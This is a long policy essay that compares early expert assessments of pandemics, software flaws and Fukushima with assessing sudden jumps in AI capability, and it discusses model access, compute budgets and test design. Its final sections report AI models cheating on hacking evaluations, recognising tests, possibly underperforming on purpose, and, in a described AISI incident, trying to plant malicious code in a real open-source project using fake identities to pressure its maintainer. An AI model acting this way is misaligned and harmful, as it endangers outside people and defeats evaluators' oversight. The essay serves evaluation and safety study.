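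The first explanation can also persist after the evidence has changed. When residents of La Gloria began falling ill in March 2009, people initially blamed a large pig farm outside the town. Health authorities suspected an unusual influenza only after three children became seriously ill in late March and early April, according to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*.

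*Possible explanations for why some countries were harder hit* describes a broader version of this problem, in which officials begin a pandemic with figures for seasonal flu and become confused when new data contradict them. Seasonal flu mostly kills people over 65. In 2009, Presanis and colleagues estimated that 0.159% of Americans aged 18 to 64 with symptoms died, compared with 0.010% of those aged 5 to 17 and 0.090% of those over 65. The estimate for people over 65 could have been off by more than a factor of ten because so few of them had fallen ill. Planners who relied on the seasonal pattern would have underestimated the danger to working-age adults.

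One sign of such a problem is a series of revisions in the same direction. If forecasters have used everything they know, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be up or down. Estimates of the SARS fatality ratio were revised upward each time, as we would expect given the delay before death. Officials first put the ratio below 4% and later at 6% to 7%, before WHO raised its estimate to 14% to 15% on May 7, 2003, according to CIDRAP's *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (2003). The final figure in Hong Kong was 17.2%.

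### Worst cases reported as forecasts

A reasonable worst case will look like an overestimate if people mistake it for a prediction. Presanis and colleagues calculated that if a tenth of Americans developed influenza symptoms, there would be between 7,800 and 29,000 deaths according to one method and between 1,500 and 2,700 according to the other. If planners assumed that a quarter of the population would fall ill, as in a typical pandemic, the estimates would range from 3,750 to 72,500 deaths. A news story could accurately report "up to 72,500 deaths" without giving readers any idea of the likely number. By December 2009, the share of people falling ill seemed to be far below a quarter.

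Worst cases quickly become extreme when they combine several pessimistic assumptions. If three independent quantities each have a one in ten chance of exceeding their pessimistic values, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a worst case as the most that could happen. John Beddington's worst case for Fukushima involved one reactor melting down, when three already had.

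### Do experts generally overestimate?

| Early estimate | Later finding | Direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 kills 0.4% of those infected | About 0.02% | Too high | Uncounted infections |
| Two-dose vaccine antibodies are 41 times weaker against Omicron | 22 times | Too high | Only 12 blood samples |
| Heartbleed could affect 66% of websites | 24% to 55% of popular encrypted sites | Too high | Market share used instead of tests |
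| Attackers will exploit Log4Shell very widely | They did so less than many experts predicted | Too high | Unclear, possibly successful defense |
| SARS kills under 4% of patients | About 15% | Too low | Deaths lag behind cases |
| 55% of Unit 1's core is damaged | Most of the fuel had melted | Too low | Gas probably escaped before monitors worked |
| Stealing keys through Heartbleed is probably impossible | Someone did it the same day | Too low | Test server had few visitors |
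| Mythos Preview completes 3 of 10 simulated attacks | A newer version completed 6 | Too low | Early checkpoint, and possibly chance |

Examples like these cannot show which kind of error is more common, because nobody has a complete list of first-week estimates. There is good reason to expect overestimates, though, because governments call in experts when the first signs are unusually alarming. Some of those signs are alarming only by chance, so later evidence will tend to be milder. Precautions also reduce the harm, which makes an accurate warning look exaggerated.

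Many early measurements are lower bounds because laboratories have not yet found every case, scanners have not reached every server, and testers have given a model only limited time. Searchers can also fail because they use the wrong method, as Cloudflare's engineers did with Heartbleed.

The evidence therefore does not support reducing every early estimate by a standard amount, which would have made the first SARS figures less accurate. It is more useful to ask how each estimate was made. Estimates of harm per case are likely to be too high when they come from the most serious cases, and estimates of reach are likely to be too low when few people have looked.

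### When to act on a pessimistic figure

*Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009 Is Associated with Severe Disease in India* reports an argument that underestimating the 2009 virus might have been far more dangerous than overestimating it. When the dangers are this unequal, it can be right to prepare for something worse than the best estimate.

For a single yes-or-no decision, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking whenever the probability is above 5%. At a probability just above that, the precaution will prove unnecessary about 19 times in 20. A series of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement, unless the people who raised them had claimed that the harm was likely.

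Other decisions are about how much to prepare. Using their first method, Presanis and colleagues estimated that if a tenth of Americans developed symptoms, 40,000 to 140,000 would need intensive care, with a central estimate of about 73,000. If being one intensive care place short is nine times as bad as having one unused, planners should keep adding places until there is only a one in ten chance of needing another. At that point, the expected harm from lacking the next place equals the expected waste from adding it. Given the range, they would prepare roughly 110,000 places, but they could still say that they expect about 73,000 patients.

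Scientists should leave this margin to the people who make the decision. If epidemiologists raise their estimate to be safe and officials then add their own margin, the country prepares for something more extreme than either group intended. The raised estimate also can't be used for a different decision with different consequences.

The argument for pessimism is strongest when a precaution is cheap and easy to reverse, such as sequencing more virus samples or installing a software update. It is much weaker for closing schools or evacuating a city, which do serious harm themselves. In those cases decision-makers also need to weigh the harm from overreacting, and a pessimistic estimate of the threat alone may lead them to the wrong choice.

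### Corrections that work

Adjusting for the delay between first symptoms and death can greatly improve an early estimate of the fatality ratio. Nishiura and colleagues applied their method to SARS in Hong Kong, using only the cases and deaths known by March 27, 2003. They estimated a ratio of 18.1% (95% range 10.5% to 28.1%), close to the final 17.2%, when simply dividing deaths by cases gave a figure that was far too low. However, they assumed an average delay of 35.9 days, which nobody could have measured reliably so early in the outbreak.

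Early in an epidemic, the observed delays before death are usually too short, because patients who will take longer to die are still alive. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* points out that ignoring this lowers the fatality estimate even after an adjustment for delay. In *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, Ge and Sun (2020) simulated three ways of calculating fatality and found that all were biased early on.

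Another common method counts only patients who have either died or recovered. It overestimated the fatality rate of SARS because deaths happened sooner than recoveries. Garske and colleagues expected it to underestimate the rate for influenza, because patients with mild cases recover quickly.

Garske and colleagues proposed splitting the calculation in two to deal with uncounted mild cases. Doctors closely follow the first few hundred patients to learn what share need hospital care, then use a larger group of hospital patients to learn what share of those die. If 5% go to hospital and 10% of those die, fatality is 0.5%. With 500 hospital patients, this method would require following 425 early cases, compared with 3,200 for estimating fatality directly. The estimate will be wrong if hospitals change their admission rules between the two stages, and it still misses people who never come to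 a doctor's attention. Finding those people requires contact tracing or antibody surveys.

A range describes an early estimate better than a single number does, but only if it covers the main sources of error. By April 21, 2009, 42 Americans who were later confirmed as cases had fallen ill, and none had died. Ignoring the delay between illness and death, this is compatible with a fatality ratio of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. With the delay that Nishiura and colleagues assumed, the limit rises to about 21%. Chance is often the smaller source of error. Presanis and colleagues showed that the choice of method mattered more than the number of patients by publishing two American estimates for H1N1 whose 95% ranges, 0.026% to 0.096% and 0.005% to 0.009%, do not overlap.

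Stating assumptions lets others see why estimates disagree. Lipsitch and colleagues could explain the tenfold gap between the two estimates of Mexican infections because both teams had disclosed the dates of their data and their assumptions about travel. Without those disclosures, officials would have had no way to choose between the estimates.

Estimates also need a date for their next revision. If infections double every three days, the epidemic will be about five times larger a week after an estimate is made. Jennifer Cole, an anthropologist who commented on the early COVID-19 figures, warned that people may doubt a changing number if scientists do not explain why it changed. A revision is easier to understand if it was announced in advance.

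Officials facing the invented virus could combine these corrections. They would see deaths equal to 0.4% of detected cases and multiply by 25 to allow for the delay, which gives 10%. If they thought laboratories were finding between 5% and 30% of infections, they would publish a fatality ratio of 0.5% to 3%. They would state the assumed delay and detection rate next to that range, along with the date they expected results from an antibody survey.

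## The networks and preparation behind fast assessments

Experts can correct an early estimate only if somebody has already arranged to collect the data they need. South African scientists had a 17-month-old laboratory network when Omicron appeared, and the engineers who responded to Log4Shell used a more than 20-year-old numbering system for software flaws. But a network of experts is not always enough. After the Fukushima accident, the United States assembled some of its best reactor specialists, and they still could not find out how much water the reactors held.

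### The laboratories that found Omicron

The Network for Genomic Surveillance in South Africa began in June 2020, when the government gave a grant to five of the country's largest public laboratories and the universities attached to them, according to Adepoju's *Why South Africa keeps detecting COVID-19 variants like omicron* (2021). Private diagnostic laboratories joined later. Links with private companies mattered because staff at one, Lancet, noticed the missing test signal that led to Omicron's discovery.

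The grant mostly connected existing laboratories. De Oliveira and colleagues, who belonged to the network, credited expert modelers, a central store of test results from public laboratories, and several laboratories that could grow the live virus. They date the start of nationwide genome surveillance to April 2020, so some of the work probably began before the grant. The network took 17 months to build, but building its laboratories and training their staff took much longer.

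The South African network sequenced only a small share of cases, but its scientists chose samples at random from across the provinces, and a fairly small random sample can reveal a new variant. By early December 2021, South Africa had published 24,000 genomes, which was 41% of Africa's total but covered only 0.8% of the country's confirmed cases. The United States had sequenced nearly 4% of its cases and Iceland 54%. If a variant causes 1% of infections, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* random samples is 1 − 0.99^*n*. The network published 249 genomes for November, and that many random samples would have had a 92% chance of including such a variant.

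Sequencing samples sooner would therefore have helped more than sequencing more of them. Anne von Gottberg, a microbiologist at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, told Adepoju that the network still needed to shorten the time between collecting a sample and sharing its genome.

Scientists would probably have discovered Omicron within days even without the South African network. Botswana's routine weekly sequencing had already produced the same genome, and so had a laboratory in Hong Kong. Von Gottberg said her colleagues knew "thanks to Botswana" that their sequences were not an error. They could make that comparison quickly because laboratories already shared genomes through GISAID, a database launched in 2008 for influenza.

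South Africa's main contribution was evidence that Omicron was spreading. Botswana's first four samples came from visiting diplomats and Hong Kong's from one traveler, so neither could show whether it was spreading in Gauteng. The South African network could measure Omicron's share of local infections, and national test records let epidemiologists look for reinfections.

The network had been slower with Beta, detecting it in late 2020, months after the earliest known sample. By November 2021, scientists also had a catalogue of mutations and their effects, a common PCR test that happened to flag the new variant, and a WHO procedure for naming variants of concern. These additions probably explain much of the improvement.

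Coverage elsewhere in Africa was uneven. WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention started a continental network of 12 laboratories in September 2020, and the number of genomes sequenced in Africa rose fivefold. But the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori said the other national systems worked poorly because governments gave them too little money and equipment. A variant that arose in one of those countries could spread for longer before anyone sequenced it.

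### Volunteers, catalogue numbers and shared analyses

When the Log4j flaw became public, Log4j's volunteer developers could immediately use Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a much older system that gives each known software flaw a unique number. The US government funds CVE, and a nonprofit called MITRE runs it.

A shared number lets strangers confirm that they mean the same flaw. The program also authorizes some software developers to assign numbers for flaws in their own products. Apache was one of them, so it could assign Log4Shell's number itself. It published the number on December 10, 2021, the same day government analysts scored the flaw's severity. Separate numbers became even more useful over the next 18 days, when Apache had to explain which of its four releases fixed which flaw.

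News of the flaw spread more informally. Many people told the Cyber Safety Review Board that they first heard of it on social media, especially Twitter, where specialists also posted ways to block attacks and examples of how attackers were disguising them.

Earlier in 2021, the US cyber agency, CISA, had created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies and government agencies share information about threats. Its members gave CISA 17 analyses of Log4Shell that the agency would otherwise have seen only days later, when the members published them. They also shared material that they never published. CISA set up Slack channels so that its staff and outside partners could talk in real time.

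Several participants told the Board that the collaborative had been an important catalyst for sharing information. It is harder to tell what the government did sooner as a result. CISA's first warning, on December 10, pointed to Apache's advisory, and its emergency directive came a week later. The analyses could help officials understand the flaw and the attacks, but no member of the collaborative had a list of the systems that contained Log4j. Early access saved days on questions that many companies were already answering, but how widely the flaw reached remained unclear for months.

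### The American nuclear experts

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran its response to Fukushima from an incident response center, where a reactor safety team analyzed the damage. By late March 2011, the team was checking its advice with seven other organizations before sending it to Japan. The group appears in NRC emails released with a status report by Bisconti (2011), an Energy Department official who worked with the NRC's staff in Tokyo.

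| Type of organization | Members |
|---|---|
| Government | NRC, Department of Energy, Naval Reactors (which oversees the navy's nuclear propulsion) |
| Naval reactor laboratories | Bettis, Knolls |
| Industry bodies | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, Electric Power Research Institute |
| Reactor maker | GE Hitachi |

Over the weekend of March 26 and 27, the eight organizations agreed on recommendations for managing the damaged reactors. Their staff had decades of experience, but the arrangement was probably new. The emails describe it as an agreement between NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko and Energy Secretary Steven Chu.

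The arrangement ran into problems almost immediately. Chu was also consulting a separate group of scientists, and on March 28 he suggested sending Japan information about removing oxygen from cooling water to lower the risk of another explosion. An NRC manager pointed out that the eight organizations were supposed to check such advice first, but said he was not going to tell the energy secretary what to do. The next day, an Energy Department official at the NRC's center asked whether his own department was "setting up a second channel to Japan."

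The two groups also disagreed about whether to flood the drywell, the part of the containment that surrounds the reactor's pressure vessel. The NRC favored flooding. The scientists feared that the water would condense steam, which could allow hydrogen to burn, and that it might block the only remaining path for releasing pressure. Nobody could measure how much water was already in the drywell, so the experts could not settle how close the water was to blocking that path.

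They also lacked simpler information. Specialists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were studying whether a nuclear chain reaction could restart in the spent fuel pools, which depends partly on the spacing of the fuel. NRC staff in Japan did not get paper drawings of the Unit 4 fuel racks until around March 31, more than two weeks after the explosion there. That same day, an NRC engineer who had heard that the Unit 3 pool might be dry warned colleagues about the danger of refilling it with ordinary water.

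Toshiba probably had some of the missing information, with hundreds of employees at the plant and in TEPCO's emergency control room. Bisconti reported on March 29 that the company had offered to answer American specialists' questions. An agreement with Toshiba before the accident might have helped the NRC more in the first week than adding experts in the United States.

### People, data, tests and permission

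A fast assessment needs qualified people, access to data, tests that are ready to run, and the authority to publish the results. The table compares five of the cases on these requirements.

| Case | People | Access to data | Ready tests | Authority to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron | Public and private laboratories | Patient samples and national test records | PCR marker, antibody assays | Scientists uploaded the genomes themselves |
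| Heartbleed | Companies and university researchers | Almost any public server would answer | Internet scanners | Anyone could publish |
| Log4Shell | Security staff worldwide | No list of affected systems | Scanners, which often missed buried copies | Anyone could publish |
| Fukushima | Operators, regulators and reactor makers | Instruments dead or misleading | A radiation threshold for declaring a core melt | TEPCO's leaders avoided the word "meltdown" |
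| Mythos Preview | AISI's staff | Anthropic provided the model | Simulated networks | AISI published six days after the announcement |

Heartbleed and Log4Shell come closest to a fair test of whether expertise alone makes assessments fast. Huge numbers of skilled engineers worked on both. Scans could identify the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, and its reach became known within days, but neither was true of Log4Shell.

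Existing tests save time because nobody has to invent and check them during an emergency. AISI had been building its tests since 2023, and Durumeric's team adapted its existing scanner. But relying on existing tests can also lead experts to focus on what is easy to measure. South Africa's laboratories were equipped to measure antibody escape, so those results arrived weeks before anyone had a good estimate of severity.

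Permission to publish can speed the release of mistakes as well as correct findings. Jaczko was free to tell Congress that the Unit 4 pool was dry, and did so within about a day, on poor evidence. TEPCO's engineers had better evidence that fuel had melted but could not say so publicly. In both cases, an accurate public account took months.

These four ingredients don't produce an assessment until someone asks for one. The US government, for example, evaluated DeepSeek-R1 in response to a policy issued months after anyone could download the model. A few cases chosen after the fact can't prove that any of the ingredients made the assessments fast, but missing ingredients explain the longest delays fairly well.

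### When reporting a threat is costly

Britain, Israel, the United States and other countries restricted travel from southern Africa soon after South Africa announced Omicron. Seven South African scientists wrote in *The Lancet* that the region would "pay a heavy economic and societal price for sharing information." They warned that this could make countries less willing to report in the future.

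They argue that nearly all the people who benefited from the extra days of warning live outside South Africa, which has less than 1% of the world's population, while the travel bans fell on southern Africa. Michael Marks of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told Adepoju that countries might now be punished for good surveillance. He also pointed out that the variant might have emerged in a country that sequenced less and so escaped the bans.

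Governments had a reason to restrict travel before they knew how dangerous Omicron was, and a delay of even a few days can help hospitals prepare. But Omicron was already in Britain and the Netherlands when the bans began, which limited what the bans could achieve. It is also unclear whether the bans have since discouraged anyone from reporting new variants, because a government that kept quiet about one would leave little evidence.

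A similar concern arose over Log4Shell. Chen Zhaojun, the Alibaba engineer who found the flaw, followed the usual practice of telling the developers first, in this case Apache. The Chinese government told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba informed the industry ministry on December 13, when the flaw was already public and 19 days had passed since Chen's email to Apache. Press reports said the government then sanctioned Alibaba for breaking China's law on reporting flaws.

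The Board could not confirm the sanction. It found no official explanation, and the ministry did not respond when asked about one. The Board still feared that such a penalty would discourage researchers from warning developers. It was also concerned that mandatory reporting might alert the Chinese government to serious flaws that it could exploit before anyone fixed them.

To make reporting less risky, a 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. The protection expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal, but a standoff in Congress has lasted more than a year, as Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information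 sharing law* (2026). Even a temporary lapse could make company lawyers hesitate during the first days of an emergency.

### What has weakened since

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative lost most of its support staff in July 2025. It had few federal employees and relied on contractors to arrange meetings, write memos and maintain its relationships with other agencies. When one company's contract expired, the number of contractors it supplied fell from more than 100 to 10, according to anonymous sources quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. An extension was waiting for approval from the homeland security secretary's office, reportedly along with more than a thousand similar requests. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid disruption but did not say what they were.

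CISA has lost nearly a third of its workforce, almost 1,000 people, since January 2025 (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026). Its acting director plans to hire 300. The losses included a disproportionate number of senior executives, according to an expert quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). New employees will not know whom to call at each company until they have rebuilt the agency's relationships there.

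The damage to cooperation was still a concern in 2026. In April, around the time of a congressional hearing, PYMNTS's *Cyber Experts Say DHS Funding Cuts Have Stalled Security* reported warnings that the cuts had made it harder for CISA to work with private companies. The administration has also proposed eliminating the agency's work on stakeholder coordination, council management and international partnerships, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Proposed CISA Cuts Spark Alarm Among Cybersecurity Experts*. DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) reports that CISA began a yearlong review of its services in October as it tried to rebuild.

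The CVE program nearly lost its contract in April 2025, but a last-minute extension kept it running. It is now under much greater pressure. By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 new entries that year, about 260 a day, according to Starks's *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026). AI has contributed to the increase. Some experts want another organization to take over the program from CISA because of the agency's budget cuts.

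One weakness is especially relevant to a flaw like Log4Shell. Tom Alrich, who works on standards for identifying software, said that a large and growing share of new entries do not identify the affected product in machine-readable form. Without that, an organization can't automatically compare a new flaw with a list of the software it uses. Someone has to match them by hand, which is slow when hundreds of entries arrive each day.

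### Where AI security experts work

The 2025 study of AI surge capacity by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and two other research groups used public records and interviews with officials and outside experts to map where American AI security experts work. Most are at private companies, with smaller groups at universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers. The leading AI companies alone employ hundreds of safety and security researchers.

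By comparison, CAISI had slightly more than 20 employees when LawAI studied it. The national laboratories, the military and the intelligence agencies also had AI expertise, but the government had no complete list of its own cleared specialists. People who understood both AI and another field, such as biology, were especially scarce. One interviewee said that government cyber agencies had many security experts but few who could manage a project combining security with AI.

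Even the faster ways of hiring outside experts have restrictions. Universities and nonprofits can lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but AI companies cannot. Agencies may hire company employees as consultants, but only if they do not do the same work as regular staff. Schedule A hiring allows a wider range of work but does not let an outside employer share the cost. Top AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while federal salaries stop in the hundreds of thousands.

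Security clearance requirements exclude many candidates. Classified work usually requires clearances that only US citizens can get, and most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad. Past drug use can disqualify or discourage others.

Conflicts of interest are hardest to avoid among the people who know the most. If one company's model suddenly improved, most of the best-informed experts outside government would work for that company or its rivals, and many would own shares in their employers. They could profit from what they learned or steer the government's decision. Federal rules generally restrict government work by people with such conflicts, and few people would sell their shares for a job lasting a few weeks. Companies might also refuse to lend their best staff during a crisis, when they would need those staff most.

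LawAI's study describes federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and RAND, as the easiest near-term source of help, because many of their employees already hold clearances and the government has contracts with them. The centers do not have enough specialists for a large emergency, so the study also proposes the reserve corps. Its members would train together, have job protections like those of military reservists, and serve under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules.

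A reserve corps would shorten the delay from hiring and clearances, which now take months. It would be less useful if its members had no access to the model or had to design their tests after arriving. The government could prepare by agreeing on access with developers in advance and having reservists practice on existing models, which would give them results to compare with a new model's.

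## Where the comparison with AI capability jumps fails

Even a reserve corps with ready-made tests would need a copy of the model, which only the developer can provide before release. A model's test scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow, its skills may span many fields, and a test can itself do harm. Some differences, however, make a model easier to assess than a virus.

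### Access before release

Scientists could study Omicron in their own patients, and anyone could read OpenSSL's code. But AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

The US government has tried to arrange access to models in advance. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize any licensing requirement.

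Thirty days would be enough for an assessment like the one of Kimi K3, which appeared within a week. But the thirty days are counted back from a release to partners, and a company that keeps a model for its own research has no such release. Developers can ask the government to classify a model still under development, but they don't have to.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI had also stopped publishing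 its research by November.

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published tests and attackers could learn from them. But secrecy may let mistakes last longer. Robert Graham's claim that Heartbleed could not expose private keys was refuted within hours because other programmers could read his argument. Secrecy also means that American officials could have a good assessment within days while hospitals, banks and allied governments have none.

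In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Politico and Bloomberg reports described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22.

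The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, more than twice as long as a first-week assessment. AISI could presumably have tested the public versions in the meantime, but it needs the developers' cooperation to switch off the filters that block hacking requests.

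A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders most while few other people have it. But a second team can check the first team's work for errors, just as Botswana's genomes reassured South African scientists that their own were not a mistake.

The dispute also showed that a developer's consent may no longer be enough to get access to a new model. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign government may therefore need Washington's approval as well as the company's.

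### Is Fukushima a closer parallel?

One company, TEPCO, ran the Fukushima plant, employed many of the people who understood it, and had reasons to play down the damage. American experts depended on TEPCO's announcements much as officials would depend on a developer's description of its unreleased model. In this respect, Fukushima resembles an AI emergency more than Omicron does.

The obstacles were different, though. TEPCO could not have given a full answer even if it had been completely open, because its instruments had failed and nobody could enter the reactors. An AI company can let outsiders test a working model as soon as it decides to, and governments can negotiate that access in advance.

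Fukushima illustrates the danger of relying on one company, but it was obvious to everyone that something was wrong, and American ships and aircraft could measure the escaped radiation without TEPCO's help. An unreleased AI model may leave no trace outside the company that built it. Officials may not know there is anything to assess unless an employee speaks up or the model causes an incident.

### Scores that rise with the computing budget

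When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, tools or more computing power. Testers call the work of bringing out a model's abilities "elicitation".

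Computing power alone can have a very large effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave models different token budgets on the same hacking tasks. The time horizons in the table again use an 80% success rate.

| Measurement | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models | About 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
| Time horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | About 4 hours (50 million tokens) |
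| Simulated attack on The Last Ones | No model finished (under 30 million tokens) | Some models finished (at least 30 million tokens) |

An increase from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, so at AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the larger budget had the same effect as about 13 months of progress. An assessor who tested a new model with the larger budget and compared it with older models' scores on the smaller one could report a jump of more than a year that came entirely from the budget.

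A small inference compute budget can also hide a real jump. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, which let them solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. The paper recommends comparing generations of models at the same budgets, over a wide range.

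A government can afford larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. A run of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so a run of 1.25 billion would cost about $250 at the same price. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, because a model has to work through a single long attempt step by step.

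Early counts of Omicron cases were lower bounds too, but epidemiologists could correct for this by testing a random sample of the population. AI testers can't draw a random sample of the possible ways to use a model, because they have no complete list of them.

They can at least look for the budget at which a model stops improving. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. This suggests more computing power would not have helped much, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau can also come from the test's limits, such as a cap on the number of steps.

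Successes need checking as well. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. If a model finds the answer through a loophole, its success may not demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure. Someone has to read the records of the attempts, which takes time in the first week.

Tests can also become too easy. Kovacs (2026) reported that this happened to the test Zero Energy, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that many comparisons with human abilities stop being useful once models are very good. A virus's growth rate, by contrast, isn't measured on a scale with a maximum score, so epidemiologists can always tell whether one variant grows faster than another.

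### Models that recognize tests

A virus does not infect cells differently because it is in a laboratory, but an AI model might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and work sessions, and asked which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors.

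The study measured how well models can tell that they are being tested when someone asks them, so it does not show how often they check for this unprompted or change their behavior as a result. Recognizing a test matters most for judging how a model tends to behave, because a model that follows the rules in a test it recognizes may not follow them elsewhere. It matters less for judging skill, since a model that breaks into a simulated network has the necessary skill whether or not it recognizes the simulation.

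*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned (had harmful tendencies its developers did not intend) because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which would make the lower bound less useful.

Testers who can see a model's internal activity could use it to judge which test results to trust. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six models, and in all of them a simple statistical classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using this activity. Developers of closed models do not usually give outsiders access to it.

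### More fields than anyone can test

For Omicron, scientists mainly needed to measure how fast it spread, how well it evaded immunity and how ill it made people. A general-purpose model might improve at hacking, biology, persuasion and fraud at once. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers several fields that matter for security, but the benchmark that EO 14409 called for and the assessment of Kimi K3 cover only hacking. When a field has no test, officials may take the lack of alarming results as reassurance.

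Progress in one field can also affect another. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. Some developers restrict access to such tools, and the restrictions would be less effective if a model with no special training in biology could write a replacement. An assessor who tested only the model's programming might miss this.

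A jump in one field is a good reason to look at the others, but it does not show how large the improvement there will be. Testers might not need to examine every field if abilities usually improve together, and there is some evidence that they do. AISI noted in May that its doubling time for hacking tasks is close to METR's figure of 4.2 months for software engineering, a related but broader skill. But these two fields overlap heavily, and DeepSeek-R1 was much weaker at hacking than at science questions. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

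More tests also produce more false alarms. If testers check 20 independent fields and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a jump, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. They would need to check any surprising result with new tasks before treating it as real, which leaves less of the week for the remaining fields.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not show how much harm to expect, because that depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. Immunity also affects how ill a virus makes people, but researchers can measure immunity with blood samples and severity with hospital records. An unreleased model has no victims to count, and nobody has surveyed every company's defenses. Log4Shell is a closer comparison, since attackers used it less than many experts had predicted.

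### AISI's July 2026 incident

Scanning a server for Heartbleed did no damage, and antibody tests took place inside laboratories. Testing a powerful AI model, however, can endanger people outside the test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI found on July 28, 2026 that models in a hacking test had acted against real people and organizations.

To compare a new simulated network with an existing one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

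Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor estimate of how often either model would do this, because the runs were not independent. One copy of a model left public messages offering to cooperate, and later copies found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

A security alert led to the discovery, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from their test computers. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the model to treat going beyond its limits as the only way to solve the task. AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time, and it acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved.

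AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Nine weeks after the incident, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. If a company had reported a jump in hacking ability in August, AISI might have had to choose between running a test it considered unsafe and doing without its most informative results.

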